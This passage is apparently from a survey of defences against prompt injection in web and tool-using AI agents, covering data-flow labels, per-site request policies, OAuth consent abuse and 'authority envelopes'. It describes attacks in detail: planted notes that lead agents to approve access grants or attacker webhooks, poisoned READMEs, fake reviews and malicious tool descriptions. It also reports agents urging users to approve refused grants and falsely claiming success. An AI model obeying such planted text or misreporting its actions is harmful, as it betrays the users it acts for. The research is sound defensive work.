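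Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In their tests, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent with no policy checks, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. The researchers labeled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company using FIDES would have to choose its labels without knowing where attackers will put their text.

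The checks also prevented the agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. The next table gives the percentage they completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

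FIDES recovered much of what the basic agent lost to the checks, except in travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

When the checks work, a stranger can still corrupt the agent's answer. For example, an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and FIDES would pass it on. Its rules protect the agent's choice of actions more strongly than the accuracy of its answers.

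Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to FIDES, which several of them had also worked on. In practice, they point out, an agent without label checks has to ask a person before each action that matters, so they measured the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* requests for approval. With o3-mini and no requests for approval, the basic agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, the basic agent with label checks completed 35.5%, and FIDES completed 50.1%.

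Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but describes the labels and policies to the planner in advance, so that it can avoid opening variables it doesn't need. By this measure, tracking data makes an agent more useful because a person has to approve fewer actions.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia in a browser, on a benchmark called WASP. They marked posts and issue descriptions as untrusted, and the site's own buttons and menus as trusted. Prudentia stopped every attack without asking for any approvals, whereas attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and site. The user's tasks were easy to protect, though, because the agent only had to post a given comment or vote for a post, and never had to read what strangers had written.

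The labels in this test were finer than origins. SOPGuard gives the supplier's delivery terms and the stranger's note the same label because they are on the same page. Kolluri and colleagues could separate a site's own content from its users' content, but this requires knowing which parts of a page users can write, and the page's address doesn't contain that information.

### ceLLMate

ceLLMate doesn't follow data at all. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, designed it to limit what an agent can do on each website by checking the requests its browser sends. They check requests because clicks are hard to write rules for. The same point on the screen may hold a "read" button on one page and a "delete" button on the next. In an early experiment, they stopped an agent from going straight to a particular site, and it got there through a search engine instead.

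A request to a website usually has a clearer meaning. The website publishes an agent sitemap, which lists its requests and what each one does, such as viewing a cart or placing an order. The site's developers or another trusted party also write policies for these actions. A policy might limit each order to $50. An agent could get around that limit by placing two $49 orders, so a policy can also limit the number of orders.

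When the user gives the agent a task, a language model chooses the smallest set of policies that the task needs. Its input is only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so a web page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the choice, and a browser extension then blocks any request that the policies don't allow. In tests on 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks, each of three models chose exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time in every category.

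To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, including deleting a project and stealing access tokens. ceLLMate blocked all 12. It increased the load time for a series of pages by 7.25% to 15%, depending on the size of the sitemap.

All 12 attacks needed an action that the user's task didn't require. The researchers left out WASP's Reddit attacks, most of which misuse a permitted action by posting harmful comments. ceLLMate can't stop an agent from misusing an action that its policies allow. It also doesn't check messages sent over WebSockets, which the same-origin policy doesn't cover either.

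Websites would have to do a lot of work to write and maintain sitemaps. The researchers wrote a 51-entry sitemap for GitLab by hand, and a site would have to update its own whenever the relevant requests changed. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the agent can be as exposed as it is now.

### Who gave the instruction?

Two of the manager's earlier tasks show what each design can establish. In one, the stranger's note led the agent to approve an access request while writing a summary. In the other, the note led it to include invoice details in a question on the supplier's page. The table shows what should happen if each design works as intended and somebody has written suitable policies and labels.

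| Design | Approving the access request | Posting the invoice details |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's full design | Blocked, if the accounting service isn't on the writable list | Allowed, unless the critic objects |
| SOPGuard | Allowed, because pressing a button writes no text | The manager has to approve |
| CaMeL | Never part of the plan | Blocked, if the supplier may not read the invoice |
| FIDES | Blocked once the agent has read the note | Blocked, if the supplier may not read the invoice |
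| ceLLMate | Blocked, because the task doesn't need it | Allowed, because the task includes posting |

Chrome's origin sets, SOPGuard and ceLLMate limit where the agent can act, where data can go or which requests the browser can send, but none of them establishes who instructed the agent. SOPGuard would show the same warning whether the manager or the stranger had asked for the invoice details, because the text comes from the accounting service in both cases. Meng and colleagues state that ceLLMate doesn't track whether untrusted text caused a request. Chrome's critic checks whether an action fits the user's goal, which is closer to establishing who authorised it, but it doesn't trace where the idea for the action came from.

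CaMeL and FIDES come closest to attribution. They can establish that an action followed from trusted text, which rules out the stranger. In principle, FIDES could be more specific, because its trust label can be a list of everyone who might have written the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, it combines their lists, much as SOPGuard combines origins. But the list would include everyone whose text the model had read, even if only one of them influenced the action. Costa and colleagues used only the labels "trusted" and "untrusted" in their FIDES experiments.

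Preventing strangers from influencing an agent's actions also blocks some tasks that users want done. In 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the right action depends on what the agent finds in the data, and many of the banking tasks ask it to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these because it can't distinguish a file that the user wants the agent to obey from one that a stranger has tampered with.

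Prudentia lets the user make that distinction. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks. If the user endorses the email once, the agent treats it as trusted and works through the list without asking for approval ten times. The endorsement shows that the user has decided to let this particular email give the agent instructions, which a record of sources can't show.

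## Should the service that receives a request check what the user authorised?

CaMeL, FIDES and the other designs that track data or limit actions run on the agent's side, so the accounting service can't assume the office manager's agent uses one. The service could check each request itself against the task the manager gave the agent, but it currently has no way to find out what that task was.

### Why the request looks genuine

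Defences against cross-site request forgery check that a request came from the service's own page. An agent passes these checks because it opens the real page, loads the form with its secret token and presses the button. The request carries the manager's cookie, and its Origin header names the accounting service. Hossen adds that the limits on framing used to stop clickjacking don't apply either, since the agent opens the page directly instead of inside an attacker's frame.

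This matters most for requests that give someone lasting access to an account. Many services handle these with OAuth, a standard that lets an application use a person's account without learning the password. The application sends the user to the service, which shows a consent screen with the application's name and the access it wants. If the user approves, the service gives the application an access token to send with later requests.

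Attackers already register their own applications and trick people into approving them on the genuine screen, which is called consent phishing. If an agent is using the manager's browser, an attacker can trick the agent into giving the approval instead of the manager.

### Two approvals nobody asked for

Hossen tested this in June 2026 with agents that used the open-source framework browser-use and either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

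In the first scenario, the user asked the agent to read a page about billing exports and summarise the next steps. A note on the page presented an access review as an unfinished task and linked to it. The review was a consent screen on another origin, where an application called Billing Export Helper requested access to the user's billing workspace.

The second scenario involved a webhook, a web address to which a service automatically sends notices of account events. The user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and a note in the guide supplied an address that belonged to the attacker. The user had delegated the setup work but had not chosen where the billing events should go.

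Each note was two sentences of routine-sounding text, and neither told the agent to ignore its task. Hossen's server recorded which actions went through, so the results don't rely on the agents' own reports. The table shows how often the approval or registration went through.

| Who asked for the action | No defence | Instruction to the model | Check at the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the note | 73 of 73 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 70 |
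| The user | 19 of 19 | 9 of 10 | 73 of 73 |
| Nobody | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 73 |

Of the 73 successful attacks, 53 were approvals and 20 were registrations. In all 53 approvals, the consent screen showed a permission code containing the word "privileged". Ten of those screens also asked the reader to review the request before approving it.

The 100% rate does not predict how often other agents would approve, because the notes were direct and prominent. On an earlier version of the consent pages, GPT-5.4 approved in only 4 of 10 runs. When Hossen made the note vaguer and put it in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

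The instruction in the middle column told Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise a grant of access. Seven of ten attacks still worked. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 attacks worked on the earlier pages, which used standard OAuth wording and had code that labelled the note as untrusted. The pages differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show which cue helped the model. The samples are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 10 is 35% to 93%. Still, a developer who tested the instruction only on the labelled pages would have overestimated how well it worked.

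### The authority envelope

The check in the last column compares each request with what Hossen calls the task's authority envelope, which is the set of parameters the task permits. For an access grant, the parameters are the application, the account and the scope, meaning the permissions the application wants. For a webhook, the only parameter is the address. The service receives the envelope *E* before the agent starts. If *a*(*r*) stands for the parameters of a request *r*, the service carries out the request only if

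*a*(*r*) ∈ *E*.

A task that asks only for a summary has an empty envelope, so the service refuses every grant. If the user asks the agent to approve Billing Export Helper for Billing Workspace, the envelope contains that application and that account. Text on a page can change what the agent requests, but it can't change the envelope *E*, because the service receives *E* before the agent opens any page.

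The envelope has to be specific. In another test, the user authorised the application for one account, but the page specified a different one. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and didn't submit the approval in any of 8 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval with the page's account in all 5 of its runs, and the service refused each time. If the envelope had contained only the application's name, the service would have accepted those requests.

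The check didn't make the agents any harder to fool. They sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, and some tried again after a refusal. The service refused all 103 requests.

These refusals are limited evidence, because an empty envelope rejects everything and Hossen's testbed had no other route to the action. The same check also allowed all 73 actions that users had asked for, which is more informative. But that result depended on the service having a correct envelope, which Hossen either wrote by hand or produced with a simple program that recognised two fixed ways of phrasing a task. A program that had to interpret ordinary requests would make mistakes, blocking actions the user wanted or allowing ones the user didn't want.

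Vague tasks can also make the service refuse legitimate requests. "Complete any pending setup tasks" doesn't include an address, so its envelope is empty and the service refuses any registration. The user then has to repeat the request with the address. Hossen didn't measure how often this would happen with real tasks.

The testbed also had no login step, didn't ask for a password again before an approval, and didn't require an administrator to approve sensitive permissions. Real services may have these protections, so some might stop these attacks without an envelope. But real applications choose which permissions to request, whereas the testbed offered only one scope for each request, so a real envelope would also have to name the scope.

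### Scopes and delegated tokens

OAuth already limits what an application can do, but its scopes are usually too broad to check what a user authorised an agent to do. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a type of operation but not the details of a particular one. For example, an agent with permission to make payments of up to $500 could pay $499 when its user had asked it to pay $100. The paper proposes that every server check whether both the operation and its details follow from the user's task, which extends Hossen's aim to all actions.

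The service also often can't tell an agent from its user. According to the OpenID Foundation's whitepaper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an agent that uses a person's browser impersonates that person, and outside services can't detect this. The whitepaper recommends an "on-behalf-of" token that identifies both the user who delegated authority and the agent.

To get such a token, the agent sends its own credential and the user's original token to the authorization server, the part of the system that issues tokens. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the server then issues a new token that lists the user and the agent separately. This improves auditing because the accounting service's records would show that an agent acted for the manager. Long chains of delegation are harder to handle. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that agents often delegate work to other agents, which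 OAuth's designers never planned for and which can require several nested tokens.

Tokens can also be stolen. Many are bearer tokens, which Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares to cash because anyone who has one can use it. Safer designs tie the token to a secret key, so that a thief would need both, or restrict the token to one service. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, also say that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that prompt injection can't make it reveal them.

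These measures protect the token from theft, but in the manager's case nobody steals it. The agent uses its own valid credentials to do what the stranger asked. Bu (2026), commenting on the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, suggested separating the component that uses credentials from the one that plans. Even if an injected note disrupts the planning, the other component can still enforce a narrower policy. But somebody has to write that policy to fit the manager's task.

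### Signed requests

Cloudflare and Google engineers are working on a way for agents to identify themselves to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a system in which each request carries a digital signature and the web address where the agent's provider publishes its keys. The website fetches the keys from that address and checks the signature. A signature is more reliable than the name a program gives for itself, which anyone can copy.

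A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorised. They leave authorisation and delegation out of the protocol. In the minimum version, the signature doesn't cover the particular page or action, so it is a weak record of what the agent requested.

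The next table lists what the accounting service could learn from each kind of evidence if the manager's agent approved the stranger's access request.

| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Session cookie | The request uses the manager's account |
| Signed request | The signer has a key published at a certain address |
| Token naming user and agent | The manager gave this agent some authority |
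| Scope | That authority covers this type of action |
| Authority envelope | Whether the manager's task named this action |

The first four could all be in order while the agent is following the stranger's note. The envelope exposes the problem, but it doesn't identify the stranger either. With it, the service can check whether the manager authorised the result without having to work out who gave the instruction.

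### MCP servers as deputies

MCP servers can also become confused deputies. The first attack listed in the Model Context Protocol's security guidance involves servers that act as proxies, passing an agent's requests to another company's service. That service may have a record only that the user once approved the proxy, not which application was using it. A different application could then get access through the same proxy without the user seeing a new consent screen. The proxy can prevent this by asking the user to approve each application separately.

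The guidance also covers token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received from an agent unchanged to another service. That service may wrongly treat the token as coming from the server itself or as already checked by the server. Bastion's *MCP Security Best Practices* says that the MCP specification forbids this practice but that it is still common. Kasselman and colleagues advise the server to exchange the token for a new one meant for the other service.

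Both rules stop one party from accidentally using another's authority, but a well-written proxy would still pass on the agent's approval of the stranger's request.

### Standards in 2026

The standards work has not yet produced a common way to send the user's task to a service. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who include engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, comes closest to a general plan. It combines existing standards and uses the word "mission" for the agent's task. Something has to translate the mission into specific permissions before the agent requests access, but the draft explicitly leaves that step out of scope. Hossen handled the same step with two fixed phrasings.

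A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted the draft and had replaced it with a new version by September. The signature protocol is also a working-group draft, and neither is a finished standard. The group responsible for OAuth held a series of meetings that month on whether some of its old assumptions still suit software that acts with less human involvement.

Work on tracing delegation has had a less certain start. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed an IETF meeting on how to keep track of agents that act for users across several services. The IETF declined the request in July, but an AUDIT session took place at its San Francisco meeting later that year. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers on how agents get limited credentials and how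 a service can trace a request back to a person. One of them shows that a single unverifiable agent undermines the checks on every agent after it in the chain.

MCP's developers have moved faster. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists stronger authorization among the changes in its July specification, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six refinements. A separate extension, now stable, lets an organisation approve MCP servers centrally, so that employees don't have to consent to each one. This gives attackers fewer consent screens to exploit, but it also moves the decision to an administrator who can't know what each employee will ask an agent to do.

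### Asking the user

A service that is unsure about a request could ask the manager to confirm it. The consent screen was supposed to do this, but in Hossen's tests the agent pressed the button itself. So a confirmation is useful only if it reaches the manager somewhere the agent can't answer it.

In one existing method, the agent asks the identity provider (the service that manages the user's login) for permission, and the provider sends a prompt to a device the user registered earlier, such as a phone. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this for sensitive requests, though they acknowledge that it wasn't designed for questions that come up during a task. They also say that a confirmation box in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorisation unless the authorisation server issues a matching grant.

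The manager may still approve the wrong thing, partly because of what the agent has said. When Hossen's check refused an access grant, the agent told the user in its final answer to approve it in 49 of 53 runs, usually repeating the note's wording. In two more runs, the agent falsely reported that the approval had gone through. It never mentioned in its final answers that the note had asked for something outside the task. A manager who receives a prompt after reading such an answer has just been told by a trusted assistant to approve it. Hossen therefore recommends that the service tell the user directly what it refused.

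The prompt must also describe the action that will actually happen. Hossen cites Kumar's research on agent frameworks that applied a person's approval to a different operation from the one the person had seen. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that prevents this by tying each approval to a standard description of the operation.

People who see frequent prompts can start approving them without reading, which is known as prompt fatigue. The agent tests by Kolluri and colleagues and van Ieperen's survey of websites both suggest that people would face many prompts, but neither these studies nor SOPGuard's tests measured how often people would then approve something harmful.

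Confirmation makes more sense for rare actions with lasting effects. The manager probably approves a new outside company only a few times a year, so they might read that prompt carefully, but a prompt before every comment or form would soon become routine.

### The cost to services

Checking an envelope takes little code. For a webhook, the request contains everything the check needs, so a company could run the check in a proxy in front of the service or in the agent's browser. Checking an access approval is slightly harder, because the service has to look up the pending request. In either case, the service has to protect every endpoint that has the same effect, or an attacker can steer the agent to one without a check.

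Getting the envelope is much more difficult. The service has to determine whether an agent is controlling the session, and the envelope has to arrive through a channel that web pages can't influence. Agents don't have to sign their requests, so an unsigned request might come from a person or from an agent that hasn't identified itself. Accepting requests without an envelope lets those agents skip the check, but rejecting them locks out ordinary users. The Origin header didn't pose this problem for long because a few browser makers could add it for nearly everyone, whereas agents come from many more developers.

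Services may also be slow to act, as they were in adopting Fetch Metadata. Many sites could rely on older defences against forged requests, but they have no such substitute against a misled agent. Their operators may have mixed feelings about agents too. Flanagan (2026) notes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agents that compare prices and buy without seeing advertisements threaten some business models.

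Flanagan worries more about privacy. A person's instructions to an agent can reveal much more than the pages it visits. Someone might ask for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline only needs to know which ticket to sell. An envelope can be limited to the parameters of one action, so it should reveal less than the full task. But identifiers that let several services recognise the same person's agent would still make tracking easier. Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

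This check is easiest to introduce in an organisation that runs agents on its own applications. The organisation controls both the agent and the service, so it can send the envelope without waiting for a standard, and it can start with the few actions that give outsiders lasting access. The manager's accounting service, however, belongs to another company. Until the two sides agree on a format, that service can ask the manager to log in again or send a prompt to the manager's phone before it grants access to the invoices.

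## When does knowing the source of a text fail to settle who is instructing the agent?

With an authority envelope, a service can check an action without knowing who wrote the text that led to it. SOPGuard, CaMeL and FIDES all depend on knowing where text came from. Even if every page, email and tool result carried a label correctly identifying its source, an agent could still act for the wrong person. Researchers have published several kinds of case in which this happens or could happen.

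### One origin, many authors

The supplier's page has one origin but at least two authors, the supplier and the stranger. Reviews, wikis and shared documents also mix authors. The university in Barth's RFC could separate its students' pages by giving each student a host name, but a website can hardly give one to every comment.

Outside companies also add text and buttons to a site's pages, often through scripts that run while the page loads. The browser treats whatever these scripts add as the site's own content. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) recorded which script created or changed each element of 1,270 real pages. The browser's usual attribution assigned 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself. Chrome's plan to hide frames from unrelated origins wouldn't hide these elements, because they aren't in frames.

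Iqbal's records are more precise than an origin, but the method treats everything the site's own server sends as trusted. If the supplier's server sends the comments along with the delivery terms, both count as the supplier's.

Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, try to separate a page's content by who wrote it, without the site's help. A language model sorts the content into four groups, depending on whether it came from the site's developer, its users, businesses it hosts (such as marketplace sellers) or outside parties such as advertisers. The model works down through the page's structure and uses clues such as a "Reviews" heading to decide who wrote a section before reading it. Nothing inside a section can have a higher status than the section. Ordinary software then removes content the task doesn't need and stops the agent from clicking on any outside content that remains.

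In the main tests, Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When not under attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata, compared with 29.9% without it. Iqbal objects that such labels rely on a model's judgment, which they are supposed to replace. The objection has some force, but Prismata rarely exposes that judgment to untrusted text. Villa and colleagues sampled more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from over 1,500 popular sites and found that the text could have influenced the decisive label in only about 0.1% of cases.

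Even a correct label of "written by a user" doesn't distinguish the stranger from a member of the supplier's staff who might answer questions in the same comment section. The manager may want the agent to rely on the staff member's answers but not on the stranger's.

### Following someone else's steps

People often want an agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote. In Hossen's webhook scenario, the user asked the agent to complete the setup tasks in a guide, and so gave the guide's author some authority over what the agent did. A label would correctly identify the guide as the source of the attacker's address, but the user had already told the agent to follow the guide.

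*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) comes close to testing this case with a perfect label. The software marks untrusted text by changing the model's internal state wherever that text appears. Because the mark isn't part of the prompt, strangers can't add or remove it through what they write. Penman trained the mark to mean that the model should not carry out instructions in the text. On AgentDojo, the benchmark that CaMeL and FIDES also used, the mark reduced the attack success rate from 12.8% to zero.

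Penman then gave another model an accurate description of the defence and let it try 222 tests against an earlier version. Every attack in which the text only claimed authority failed. In the successful attacks, the developer had told the model to follow the steps in a document, and the model carried out the marked steps as though the developer had written them.

Setting a limit on the delegation didn't reliably help. In one set of tests, the developer told the model to follow a procedure but never to produce a particular phrase, which the procedure called for. The results split four to two across six nearly identical versions of the test. Penman's training data contained no rules for limited delegation, and he leaves such rules to future work.

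Coding agents face this problem whenever they install software, because the instructions usually come from a project's README file. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) added harmful steps to README files from 500 real projects and asked an agent to install the projects. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, sent private data to an outside server in up to 85% of runs. That model is much older than today's, so the rate is a poor guide to current products.

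The researchers also asked 15 people to review three of the files each for unclear writing, and nobody identified the added steps as suspicious. The reviewers might have done better if they had been told to look for security problems, but someone skimming a file before handing it to an agent probably isn't looking for an attack either.

One way to handle delegation is to make the source only part of the decision. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SpanGuard*, split each tool result into blocks where the subject seems to change. A small language model then judges each block using the user's request, the block's text, and a record of which tool and field it came from. It asks two questions:

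1. Does the block contain an instruction to the agent?
2. If so, does the user's task authorise both the instruction and its source?

SpanGuard deletes any block that the model doesn't clearly approve. On AgentDojo, with an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini, it reduced the attack success rate from 30.79% to 0.32%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 73.68% to 70.53%.

These attacks came from six standard templates, and most asked for something unrelated to the user's task. The webhook scenario is harder because the user delegated the setup without choosing an address, so the judging model would have nothing to compare the attacker's address with.

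### False facts

A text can change what an agent does without telling it to do anything. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) separates misinformation from prompt injection for this reason, and notes that a false claim can change which tool an agent picks, what values it enters or whether it acts at all. For example, if a page gives the wrong bank details for the supplier, the manager's agent could pay a stranger while following the manager's instructions.

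Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested agents that search the web and write reports. They intercepted the agents' search results and added a short recommendation to the agents' copy of a page that the public can edit, leaving the real page unchanged. When they asked one agent about Mexican restaurants near Austin, it recommended a restaurant that doesn't exist and cited the Reddit page where it had found the name. The agent cited its source correctly and still repeated the false claim.

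The chance that a report names a planted product or business is

Pr(named) = Pr(page returned) × Pr(named | page returned),

where the last term is the chance that the report names it once the search has returned the altered page. With as few as 13 words added to a single search result, that last term was 38 to 51%. When the researchers put the recommendation in a full Reddit thread, where it made up at most 4% of the text, the figure was 30 to 53%. The share of all reports affected would be lower, because the search doesn't always return the page.

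Across 176 questions, user-written pages made up 17 to 23% of the addresses that three open-source agents retrieved, and the same few pages kept appearing. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. User-written pages also made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but the researchers couldn't test the whole attack on Gemini without posting false text on the live web.

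Labels would make it easy to exclude user-written pages. Excluding them stopped the attack but made the reports worse, because the pages contain a lot of useful information. Filters for unusual text didn't reliably detect the planted recommendations.

Defences against injected instructions don't necessarily help with false data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested defences that let through at most 0.7% of injected instructions and found that attacks using false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. These attacks made a stranger's text look like data from a trusted source, so a reliable source label, checked outside the model, could stop many of them. It wouldn't have stopped the restaurant recommendation, which was openly presented as a Reddit comment.

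Villa and colleagues leave fake reviews out of Prismata's scope, calling them a moderation problem older than web agents. Moderators do have a role. After an early version of the Cornell Tech study by Zhang and colleagues appeared, the moderators of a medical supplements forum recognised that their forum was a target and changed their practices. But a shopper who delegates a purchase to an agent may never see a suspicious review, and so may not get the chance to ignore it.

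### Memory

An agent can also remember a fact but lose track of where it came from. In the University of Washington tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas, Gemini in Chrome and Comet sometimes used information from earlier conversations about other sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet combined the animals Alice liked from several pages into one list. A malicious site could have added an animal to that list by stating that Alice liked it, without any prompt injection.

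The same thing could happen with more serious information. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a fake banking site that gives a false phone number. The agent might recognise the site as fake when it visits, but when the user later asks for the bank's number, it might find only the number in its memory and no record that the site was fake. They didn't carry out this attack, but they saw ChatGPT confuse which page its information had come from, which makes the scenario plausible.

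Saving the label with the text would solve the phone number problem, but it helps less when an agent remembers permissions, because permissions have limits and can expire. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies agents that keep a running record of who may authorise purchases, responses to security incidents, or financial trades. The agents are instructed to link each entry to the messages that support it. A correct link shows where a permission came from, but the agent could still have left out a spending limit or missed a later message that withdrew the permission.

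### Relays between agents

Suppose one agent reads the supplier's page and sends a summary to a second agent, which handles the manager's accounts. The summary's immediate source is the first agent. If the second agent trusts the first, it may accept a request in the summary that it would have refused from a web page.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) collects several reasons for concern from earlier research. Agents may trust messages from other agents more than messages from outside. Each new summary can change a message's meaning or drop a restriction. And an agent that sees only part of a task can't easily check whether, say, an address is the one the user asked for.

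Malla and Siby also compared single agents with teams that had the same task, model and tools. In one of their three attacks, material on a website made the agents keep handing the task to each other instead of finishing it. The attack had no effect on single agents, but it succeeded against teams 80% of the time on average with three of the four models. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted it and detected it 92% of the time.

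The results for all three attacks are good evidence that dividing work among agents can create new weaknesses, though they depended heavily on the model. They don't measure how often an agent accepts an outsider's request because another agent passed it on.

The last step in a relay can be a person, as when the agents in Hossen's tests advised users to approve access that the service had refused.

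### Tool descriptions

An agent needs a description of each tool to know when and how to use it. With MCP, that description comes from whoever wrote the server, which may be another company. Choi and colleagues point out that agents typically keep tool descriptions in the system prompt, alongside the developer's rules. An outsider's text can therefore end up where the model's most trusted instructions normally go.

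*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated how the description of an ordinary-looking tool could lead an agent to hand over its user's cloud credentials.

Labelling each tool description with its server would help, but the agent can't ignore all instructions from that source, because a description that gave no guidance would be useless. The server's author has authority to explain the tool, but not to direct the rest of the agent's work. Some harmful descriptions stay within that role, such as those in *AgentSafeEvo* that exaggerate what a tool can do, misrepresent its results or recommend unsafe settings.

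### The dispute over the web comparison

Researchers disagree about how much the history of web security can help here. Trail of Bits argues for extending the same-origin policy to agents because the attacks it carried out closely resemble cross-site scripting and request forgery. Developers already understand origins, and browsers have used them for decades. Comparing origins also gives the same result however persuasive a page is. Roesner and Kohlbrenner similarly want browser makers to separate agents by origin and keep reliable records of where information came from.

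Critics can object that an origin is the wrong unit for much of what agents read. Trail of Bits' own attack through an Instagram message could take place entirely within one origin. The rule Trail of Bits proposes is also very restrictive, since it counts every attached file as a separate origin and a web search as several. If the rule were applied literally, an agent couldn't search for a supplier and then open the supplier's page. Supporters can answer that even a coarse rule would have prevented some of the worst attacks, such as the one in which Comet copied a passcode from Gmail to Reddit.

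David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous, because language models may never have an equivalent of parameterised queries, and developers who expect one may build systems that aren't safe without it. He recalls that SQL injection led to about a decade of compromises before better defaults made it rare, and fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern. Villa and colleagues make a similar point about cross-site scripting. Websites can remove code from a comment, but they can't remove everything an agent might read as an instruction, because those instructions are written in ordinary language.

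This argument is strong for models but weaker for the systems around them. CaMeL keeps outside text away from the model that plans, and David C himself points developers to that work. Penman goes further and compares his mark to a processor feature that stops a computer from running data as code. The comparison is only partly right, because the model has to learn to respect the mark. An attacker with access to the model's internals defeated the mark on 72% of 50 test items, which fell to 14% after further training.

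David C's warning about SQL injection also applies better to some web attacks than to others. He prefers to treat the agent as a confused deputy, which is how Valsorda classifies cross-site request forgery. Services stopped forged requests by checking what had caused them, without separating instructions from data. A developer can therefore accept the warning and still learn from the history of forged requests.

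Others would put less effort into tracing instructions and more into limiting the damage. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the manager's agent couldn't approve anything after reading the stranger's note. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. Hossen would enforce the limit at the service, where the action takes effect.

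Iqbal's system, INTACT, assumes that an attacker can persuade the model. It shows the model one page element at a time and lets it act only on that element, and only in ways the element allows. A heading can't cause a click on a payment button, whatever text it contains. INTACT also asks the user before acting on third-party content. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past its planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. Showing elements separately disrupted 3.7% of tasks and made the agent slower.

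Limits like these don't require anyone to recognise an attack. But they don't prevent harm that falls within the user's request, such as a recommendation for a restaurant that doesn't exist. The attacks that remain under INTACT reach a user who may approve them. Dropping privileges also rules out some delegated work, because an agent installing software from a stranger's README needs to run commands while reading it.

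Most of these limits still depend on attribution. Software can't reduce an agent's privileges to those of a text's author without identifying that author, and INTACT has to identify which elements came from third parties. Hossen's envelope avoids this by taking its authority from the user's request, but it works only if the request is specific enough for the service to compare the action with it.
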